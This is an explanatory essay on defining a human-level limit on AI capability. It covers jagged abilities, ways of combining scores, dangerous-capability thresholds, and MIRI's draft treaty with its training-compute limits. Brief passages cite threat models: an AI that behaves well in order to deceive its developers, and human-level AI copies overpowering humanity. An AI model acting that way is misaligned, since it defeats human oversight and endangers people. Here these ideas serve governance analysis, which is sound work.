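# How to define a human-level limit on AI capability when AI abilities are uneven

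## What a human-level limit must specify

A human-level limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that would keep AI systems from becoming much more capable than people, either for a set period or until researchers can show that stronger systems are safe. It is one kind of ceiling, which is any limit on AI capability, however measured. Supporters see it as a middle course between halting AI development immediately and letting it continue to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

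One argument for such a limit is that it would keep AI for longer at a level where people can correct their mistakes. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that developers must get alignment right, meaning that the AI pursues the aims they intend, on the "first critical try" with a dangerously intelligent system, because failure would leave nobody to try again. With weaker systems, developers can watch things go wrong and learn from it. Yudkowsky doubts that these lessons would carry over to stronger systems, because some problems, such as an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers, may first appear only there. He also does not put the critical point at "human level". His examples are things a system can do, such as breaking into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

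The other part of the case is about labour. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that safety research takes time and that human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, so AIs may have to do much of the work. Any restrictions on AI would then have to allow AIs good enough for that work, and enough computing power to run them. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, lists both reasons but rejects the conclusion, because an AI able to speed up safety research can also speed up the building of stronger AI. It will probably be better at the latter, since gains in capability are easier to measure. A useful limit has to lie above the point where AI helps alignment researchers and below the point where its failures can no longer be corrected, and it is not clear that there is any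 room between the two.

### How developers build, run and test a model

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern. In training, a computer runs the model on large amounts of data and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, measure this work by the total number of arithmetic operations, most of which are floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second. At its full speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy more than 50,000 such chips for a week.

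Developers follow the first large training run with post-training, in which they refine the model on selected examples or reward it for good answers. Heim and Koessler estimated that such improvements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, although post-training usually took only about 1% of the compute of the first run. They advised regulators to count only the first run. That advice predates "reasoning" models, which use much more compute in post-training, so a full count of training compute now has to include both stages.

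Running a finished model on a task also takes computation, known as inference compute. Developers usually run the model inside scaffolding, software that gives it tools, a memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. A capability test gives the model tasks, usually with some scaffolding, and scores the results against a fixed standard or against people. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers failed to bring out what it can do.

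### What "human level" leaves open

A human-level limit must first specify which people AI is compared with. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that beats large, well-organised groups of experts. A system at expert level on every task, but no higher, falls between the two terms. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, sets the level of concern at AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. A definition from two surveys of AI experts, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), compares machines with ordinary workers.

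| Definition | People compared | Tasks | Conditions | What counts as the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Median human | Most cognitive tasks | Not specified | One system, roughly equal to one person |
| Human-level AI, Dickens | Skilled humans | Most jobs | Not specified | Not specified |
| High-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts | Human workers | Every task, except where being human is itself the advantage | Unaided, and cheaper than the worker | Machines in general |
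| "Powerful AI", Amodei | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields | 10–100 times human speed, with the tools of a remote worker | A model and its millions of copies |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Virtually all | At least about ten times faster than the experts | Possibly millions of copies |

A limit at the top row would permit very different machines from a limit just under the bottom row, yet people describe both as stopping short of superintelligence. The human standard also changes, because people with better tools can do more. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and asking it. To rule this out, they give their hypothetical experts only the technology of 2010. A legal limit would need a similar cut-off, including a rule on whether the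 people in the comparison may use AI.

The choice of tasks causes more trouble, because AI systems are already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Grace (2015) pointed out that if skills develop at different rates, an AI that finally has every human skill will be well past human level in many of them, such as arithmetic.

An AI's ability on a task can be expressed as a ratio r, its performance divided by the human standard for that task. Forecasters who ask when human-level AI will arrive usually mean the moment when the smallest r reaches 1, when the AI at least matches the human standard on every task. A literal human-level ceiling would instead require that the largest r not exceed 1, but a pocket calculator already breaks that rule at arithmetic. Between these extremes, a regulator could limit the average r, the share of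 tasks on which the AI exceeds the human standard, or r only on tasks relevant to danger.

Whether a system counts as human-level can depend on which average is used. A hypothetical system that performs at ten times the human standard on half of all tasks and at a tenth of it on the other half has a geometric mean of exactly 1, which is human level, but an arithmetic mean of about 5. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nonetheless recommends that the US government track frontier models with a single index, ideally including some private tests so that developers cannot train towards them. Such an index may work well for following a trend. Carlsmith warns against treating AI capability as one-dimensional, since narrow systems, or systems that act less independently, might bring many of the benefits without the usual worries about loss of control. AI Impacts considered a looser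 standard, under which an AI would count as human-level once it was competitive with a person overall. That standard could class a microscope as superhuman, because a company may already pay more for one than for a worker.

A human-level limit must also specify the time, tools and money allowed in the comparison. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that matches a person at any cost from AI that does so at a person's wage, and Grace thought the first could arrive years before the second. The wage level matters for effects on jobs, while the relevant level for danger is the one a rich company or a state could reach by spending heavily. The gap between these two levels is also narrowing quickly. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000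 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A model that stays below a ceiling on a given test budget might therefore exceed it some years later on the same budget, because the money would buy longer runs and more attempts.

A human-level limit must also specify whether it applies to one model, one running copy of it, or everything an organisation runs. This distinction hardly arises for people, because they can't be duplicated. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that even "merely human-level" AI could overpower humanity through numbers. Because training such a system would take far more computation than running it, he estimated that the same hardware could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The estimate is old and assumed a first human-level system around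 2036. Amodei's more recent estimate is millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of work in a year, before any losses from poor coordination. Genewein and colleagues add that a copy can keep everything the original has learned, and that copies can pool new lessons in a way that human colleagues cannot.

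So a cap on each model may leave the larger quantity uncapped. Some proposals therefore limit more than the model. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes capping all the computation a developer spends on research, with a separate cap on single training runs to guard against evasion. One option from the AI Futures Project instead restricts use, letting companies automate their AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. A company could still train a stronger model under that rule, but it would have to wait before using that model to help develop the next one.

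### Five questions for any ceiling

Heim and Koessler assess training compute as a basis for regulation using several criteria, including whether it tracks risk and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria also suit other measures, and adapting them to a capability limit gives five questions.

1. Does the measure track danger? For training compute the connection runs through three links. More compute goes with smaller prediction errors, smaller errors go with greater ability, and greater ability goes with greater risk. None of the links is tight, and Heim and Koessler call the result a very crude proxy.

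2. Can anyone know the value before the system exists? Developers can estimate training compute from the planned design and the amount of data. A test score has to wait until there is something to test, and by then the developer already holds a system that someone could steal or misuse.

3. Can an outsider check it? The companies that rent out computing power can count its use without seeing a developer's designs. Testing ability may require access to the model and to commercial secrets.

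4. What gets round it? Better algorithms are the plainest case for a compute limit. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to draw level with a leader who has paused. With a hundredth of the compute it takes about four and a half years. Heim and Koessler class this as natural progress and not as evasion, which is a fair distinction when the aim is to assign blame. For a ceiling it makes little difference, since the stronger system exists either way.

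5. What happens when the level is wrong? A low threshold catches harmless models and a high one misses dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds mainly as a first filter that triggers reporting and closer study, so an error on the low side costs mostly effort. A ceiling forbids. Set too low, it deprives alignment researchers of the help that was half the reason for having it, and set too high, it lets a developer pass the critical point lawfully. Their general rule is that cruder measures should carry cheaper and less final requirements, which counts against resting a ban on compute alone.

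### Inputs, general ability and dangerous capabilities

Definitions of a limit fall into three groups by what they measure. An input limit restricts what goes into a system, such as training compute or hardware speed. A limit on general ability or autonomy restricts how well a system performs across many tasks, or how long a task it can complete without help. A dangerous-capability threshold concerns what a system can do in a named area, such as biology, hacking or automated AI research.

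The closest published grouping differs slightly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds for compute, capability and risk, where risk means the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. For instance, the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for decisions in theory, but they find estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis. They recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using that figure to choose which capabilities trigger action. A figure for acceptable risk can therefore inform a limit from any of the three families, but it cannot yet replace them.

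Limits on general ability come closest to the ordinary sense of "human level", but they leave unspecified everything that phrase does. Input limits avoid the comparison with people, but they are only loosely connected to what a system can do. Dangerous-capability thresholds can also avoid that comparison. If the worry is that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, its skill at chess or translation is irrelevant, so uneven abilities don't undermine the definition. However, such a threshold covers only dangers that people have already identified, and Yudkowsky was largely concerned with problems that first appear in systems stronger than any yet tested.

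## Uneven ability in the models of 2026

The leading AI models of late 2026 have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, yet they fail more than half the tasks in some tests of office work. Researchers call this unevenness jagged capability. A rule that sets a human-level limit has to classify each model as over or under it, and the result can depend on how the rule combines the model's skills.

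### Abilities above expert level

In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that every space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to that sphere in a stricter, smooth sense. The model constructed a space that meets the first condition but fails the second. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the proof-checking program Lean accepted the proof of one. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) calls the conjecture the last great problem of geometric topology. Morrison, a former research mathematician, had helped develop the methods behind a second proof in the papers, so the model built partly on human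 work.

Three months earlier, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that this took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents.

Results like these are hard to place on a scale where human performance equals 1. Nobody had solved the problems, so there is no human score to divide by.

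Physics allows a more direct comparison. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which a world expert could finish in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without hints but with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Without web search it got 46, but the physicists ran each test only once, so the difference may be chance. They initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then checked and found the errors in their own solutions.

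Even so, AI agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the earlier stages of research, when a physicist has to choose a question worth asking and, if it proves too hard, find an easier one that is still interesting. In their experience, agents do this poorly, and when asked for new problems, they dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues have no measurements to support these impressions. If they are right, a single score for "physics" would average very different abilities at the earlier and later stages of research.

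### Weaker abilities

One weakness developers measure is hallucination, or stating false things as fact. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 4.2% for that model on the company's own hallucination test, where lower is better. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 12.2%. To use such a score in a human-level limit, a regulator would also need to know how people score on the same test.

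Astra also scores lower on tests of office work than on mathematics. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a research mathematics test, but 72.6% on a test of general computer use, 41.4% on a professional-work test called AutomationBench, and 40.9% on OpenAI's own data science tasks. The lower scores show room to improve, but they don't show that Astra is worse than people at office work, because each test's designers choose its difficulty and a typical employee might score below 41%.

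Simple puzzles used to be the standard example of a task that was easy for people and hard for AI. *The Shape of AI*, an essay by Ethan Mollick, contrasted AI's trouble with simple visual puzzles and running a vending machine with its success in very hard mathematics. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts models into unfamiliar games to see how well they learn. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that those two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7%, and that on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person tested.

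Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with different scaffolding, which preserved the model's reasoning between steps. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize had chosen simple scaffolding because it makes shortcomings easier to see and comparisons between models fairer. Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an eightfold rise. Scaffolding may therefore account for part of a model's apparent weakness.

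ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a single game. There is less evidence about whether models get better at a job over several months. OpenAI now lets Astra keep notes during long coding jobs and search its earlier work, but it is less clear that Astra becomes more skilled as a result.

### Two ways to describe the profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points. Testers give an AI system tasks adapted from those used on people and add up the points. A score of 100% means the system is AGI.

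| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave only these two scores, so the total for current models is unknown. It is presumably higher, since reasoning about unfamiliar problems was one of GPT-5's gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total. A system could score 90% overall with a zero for long-term memory storage, and this kind of amnesia would severely limit its use. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

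The scoring is also poorly suited to setting a ceiling, because it was designed to measure how far a system falls short of a person and can't show how far a system exceeds one. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, and a model that disproved a famous conjecture would get the same score.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Google DeepMind researchers Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that extends above human level, up to a point. They express each ability as a z-score, z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is the model's result, μ is the human average and σ is the standard deviation among people. A z of 2 means two standard deviations above the average person. The comparison group can be ordinary adults or experts. The set of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index, J.

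The worked example uses a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z-score of 1.99 on the competition and −1.02 on the puzzles, for an average of 0.49 and a J of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had 2.29 and 0.47, so the average rose to 1.38 while J fell to 0.91. The newer model was less jagged because it improved most on the puzzles, where its predecessor was weak. A low J doesn't show whether a system is near human level, because a system that was equally superhuman at everything would have a J of zero.

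This method also loses information about the highest scores. Morris and colleagues suggest cutting off z-scores at a fixed value, such as 3, so that extreme results don't dominate the index. Tests made for people also limit z-scores, because even the most capable system can't score above 100%. Using the same human figures, GPT-6 Astra's 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 would be a z-score of about 1.50, and a perfect score would be only 1.57. To enforce a ceiling, a regulator would need harder tests and a way to estimate what people would score on them.

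*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind framework, also compares AI systems with human cognitive abilities. It starts from the premise that the lack of a clear way to measure progress may hinder responsible governance.

### Combining the skills into one verdict

Suppose a regulator sets expert level at 1.0 for each of five skills. A system scores 3.0 in mathematics, 1.4 in coding, 0.6 in long-run planning, 0.3 in learning on the job and 0.9 in persuasion. Whether the system exceeds a limit of 1.0 depends on how the rule treats the five scores.

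| Rule | Result | Verdict | If planning rises to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any skill counts (highest score) | 3.0 | Over | 3.0, over |
| Arithmetic mean of all five | 1.24 | Over | 1.28, over |
| Geometric mean of all five | 0.93 | Under | 0.98, under |
| All skills must pass (lowest score) | 0.3 | Under | 0.3, under |
| Mean of coding, planning and persuasion | 0.97 | Under | 1.03, over |

The last rule leaves out mathematics and learning on the theory that the other three abilities matter most for danger. This seems reasonable, but near the threshold, a small change in one score can decide whether a system is legal. A system that scores 0.8 on planning is still clearly worse than an expert planner, yet the small improvement to 0.8 makes the whole system illegal. Measurement error could easily be as large as that improvement.

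The four rules that use all the skills are cases of the generalised mean. For n skills with scores r₁ to rₙ, it is M = ((r₁^p + … + rₙ^p) / n)^(1/p). Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. It approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity and the highest score as p goes to plus infinity. The smaller p is, the more the weak skills pull the result down.

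*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses this family to correct the plain average in the Hendrycks definition. It combines results over a range of p, which lowers GPT-5's score to about 24%. This correction is reasonable for judging whether AGI has arrived, but it makes a ceiling too lenient, because one very poor score can offset extraordinary scores elsewhere. A ceiling needs a p of at least 1, and with p = 2 the example system would score 1.56. Even then, a model with a spike in one ability could stay under the ceiling if its developer left it bad at something harmless.

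The list of skills matters as much as the formula. If the regulator divided learning on the job into three skills, each scoring 0.3, the arithmetic mean would fall from 1.24 to 0.97 and the same system would become legal. There is no natural list of skills. Morris and colleagues note that psychological theories list ten to twenty broad abilities, while a European catalogue of professional skills has about 14,000 entries.

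The ratio of a model's performance to an expert's also depends on the unit of measurement. If an expert gets 90% of answers right and a model gets 98%, the model is 1.09 times as good measured by correct answers and 5 times as good measured by errors. Z-scores avoid this problem but require good data on how people vary.

Gans (*Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, 2026) recommends that AI providers report performance by type of task, so that organisations can weight the results for their own use. A regulator could weight the results by danger, but would have to defend the weights. *On Jaggedness* (2026) observes that people's overall view of AI's abilities seems closely associated with whether they judge it by its best or its worst performance. Arguments about how to combine the results are therefore likely to repeat older arguments about how capable and how dangerous AI is.

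### When the weakest skill reaches human level

The "all skills must pass" rule matches the forecasters' sense of human-level AI, but it is a very loose ceiling. In the example, which illustrates Grace's point about uneven progress, learning on the job has to improve by a factor of 3.3 before the rule applies. If the other skills improved at the same rate, the system would by then score 10 in mathematics, 4.7 in coding, 3.0 in persuasion and 2.0 in planning. Even if developers raised only the three skills below 1.0, and only to 1.0, the system would still score 3.0 in mathematics and 1.4 in coding.

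The rule might also give little warning. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% during 2026, so a regulator who had treated the low scores as a safety margin would have had at most months to react.

The "all skills" rule has a more serious difficulty if weak skills hold back strong ones. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its worst parts, and they consider long-term memory perhaps the most important bottleneck. On that view, a system with excellent reasoning and no lasting memory is much less useful than its reasoning score suggests, which makes the rule look safer. But fixing the memory would then make all the other abilities more useful at once, and the more weak skills hold back strong ones, the larger the jump would be when the last gap closes.

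A regulator could cap the bottleneck itself, for instance by forbidding systems that go on learning after training. But the regulator would have to identify the right bottleneck, and developers can often work around one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers use very long inputs to make up for missing memory and search tools to make up for unreliable recall. They regard these as brittle substitutes that give a false impression of general ability. For a limit based on danger, whether the system can finish the task matters more than whether its memory is genuine.

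### Thresholds for particular capabilities

These problems lead some people to conclude that limits should name specific dangerous capabilities instead of "human level". Hendrycks and colleagues give this view some support by listing several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can create pandemic pathogens, attack critical infrastructure or carry out AI research without human help. None of these systems needs a complete set of human skills.

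GPT-6 Astra gives a strong reason not to base a capability limit on one general score. According to OpenAI, it meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. On a general index compiled by Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9. But when OpenAI tested whether models could turn software flaws from the previous three months into working attacks, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. A limit based on the index would barely have reflected this difference.

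Ability can be uneven even within a single named capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of OpenAI's tests of turning known flaws into attacks, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym. OpenAI added the test on recent flaws partly because models might have seen the older ones before. Averaging the three scores would bring back the problem of choosing weights. In a dangerous area, the regulator would do better to ask whether a system can do the harmful thing at all. Expert testers found that Astra, without its production safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in hardened browsers, and failures on other tests do little to offset that finding.

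Morris and colleagues reply that general ability still matters. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge, so a spike in one narrow skill is rarely enough. They describe general ability as a floor from which spikes rise, and they expect dangerous spikes to become more likely as the floor rises. They also think a very jagged system may be less likely to escape human control, since it depends on people for the abilities it lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier studies that found many AI abilities closely correlated with training compute, which fits the idea of a common floor. Whether the floor predicts particular dangers is still untested, and Morris and colleagues call for research on it.

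The reply seems right about warning signs. Since a fixed list leaves out unknown dangers, a rise in general reasoning is a good reason to test more widely. Such a rise is a weaker reason to make general ability the limit, because a model's weaknesses protect people only if nobody else supplies the missing skills. Engineering work is a major bottleneck in AI research, as Morris and colleagues note. A model that was superb at coding but poor at coming up with ideas could still greatly speed up a team that already had good ones.

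## The MIRI draft agreement: limiting training compute

A limit on training compute avoids the problem of combining uneven skills because it doesn't depend on what a model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a limit in a draft treaty written for MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs worldwide, possibly for decades, until researchers can build superintelligence safely. The draft is meant to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research, so its limit is not strictly a human-level one. A compute limit set at human level would work the same way with a different threshold.

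### The thresholds and definitions

The draft sorts training runs by size.

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and estimated FLOP beforehand, and inspectors from the United States and China must both approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

A technical body could grant exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. *Article IV*, a parallel version of these rules written to accompany a book, has the same numbers but treats no response from the agency within 30 days as approval.

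The largest group of chips that anyone could keep outside monitored facilities has the power of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, those chips would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years.

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence twice. Their introduction describes AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while the legal definition in Article II covers any AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An uneven system could meet the legal definition but not the introduction's, for instance if it was superb at strategy and biology but mediocre at writing. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets the legal definition, so in practice the draft relies on FLOP counts instead, and presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to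 build superintelligence.

A "training run" is any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches that try out many settings. "Post-training" is any run after the first large one, as well as all further training of models that existed before the treaty. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, so developers can't lower the count by using less precise numbers. The definitions leave open whether compute is added up across successive post-training runs on one model. If it isn't, a developer could do ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 9 × 10^23 in total, without breaking the limit, although each run would need approval.

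An earlier treaty draft, written by Miotti and Wasil in 2023–24, regulated systems from 10^21 FLOP and banned those above 10^24. It also contained two prohibitions that MIRI's draft does not. It explicitly banned human-level AI, defined as AI with human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, regardless of the compute used. It also prohibited possessing and using systems above the 10^24 limit, which would have covered models already in service.

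Proposals disagree on where to set the compute limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a limit. The bans start at 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft, at 10^25 in another proposal and at 10^27 in the other two, so the strictest and loosest limits differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Why training compute predicts ability

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the team would prefer to limit abilities directly, but chose compute because developers can estimate it before training. The usual formula is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For example, training a model with 40 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just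 inside the limit. Training the same model on twice the data would go far over it.

Scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of many sizes, describe how ability improves with compute. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its "loss" measures how wrong the predictions are. Loss roughly follows L = E + kC^(−α), where C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and k and α are constants fitted to the data. α is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the loss by only 11%. But the improvement is regular enough that companies use small training experiments to predict how well a much larger model will do.

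MIRI warns that loss means little by itself, so someone still has to connect it to abilities that matter. The constants also hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the connection between compute and ability, measured by scores on the broad benchmark MMLU-Pro, in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among models from the same developer and period, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but explained only 32% of the differences in scores across all the models. Even after adjusting for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as models at the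 10th.

Training compute is an awkward basis for a ceiling because it predicts ability best at the frontier, where developers keep using more of it. Under a ban, the strongest new models would all use just under the permitted amount of compute, and the differences between them would come mostly from data and technique. Something similar has already happened without a ban. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI.

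### Why 10^24

The limit is a little below the training compute of several models that were near the frontier in 2025. Scher and colleagues list V3 and R1, both from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, at about 3 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 had passed 10^25, the first being GPT-4.

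MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the right decision is to brake. The team also thought the models of 2025 might be close to some dangerous abilities, because AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A low limit leaves a margin for algorithms to improve before a treaty comes into force, which the team expected to take one or two years. The lower threshold, 10^22, is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't exceed it by accident.

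MIRI calls the resulting limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods available before the treaty, is not enough for superintelligence. The limit is set at a scale of training that looked safe in 2025, with some room for error. This reasoning doesn't compare AI with people, so a regulator who wanted a human-level limit would need a different argument.

### How the limit drifts

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers measure this with effective compute, which after t years is C × g^t, where C is the compute used in training and g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. If g is 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP after three years is equivalent to a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. The draft's unchanged limit would then permit much stronger models.

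The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who looked at models from 2012 to 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. Estimates from more recent models are higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher measured how quickly the least compute needed for a given benchmark score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

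| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after one year | After three years | Time until 10^24 matches an earlier 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 6.6 years |
| 3× | Rate cited in the MIRI draft | 3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^25 | 10^27 | 2 years |
| 20× | Scher's forecast | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^27 | 1.5 years |
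| 60× | Scher's weighted average | 6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.1 years |

The lower rows are less certain than the upper ones. Epoch AI explains that many estimates rest on a handful of models, developers often keep their training compute secret, and some models do better on benchmarks than in real use. A treaty that would be safe at 3× would be useless after two years at 10×, so designing one requires a better estimate than anyone has.

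Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This is the cost of running models, not training them, and part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used prices for open models, to limit the effect of competition, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. It found an efficiency gain of about threefold a year.

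The drift might also slow once a ban was in force. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern features from small models to measure each one's contribution. These features, together with others from earlier studies, accounted for less than a hundredfold of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012–2023. Most of the rest seemed to come from innovations that help more as training gets larger, above all the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer. In these experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If progress depends on scale in this way, a ban that stops training runs from growing would remove part of the drift.

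Researchers disagree about how much growing training compute contributes to measured algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments at no more than about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI reports that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and credits better data more than scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for growth in compute to add much to the measured rate. On that view, the capability attainable under a fixed compute limit would keep rising at close to its present speed.

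### Adjusting the limit and restricting research

The limit could be lowered as algorithms improve. In an emergency, the head of the draft's technical body could lower it immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The technical body would test models trained in the monitored range to see how far methods had advanced.

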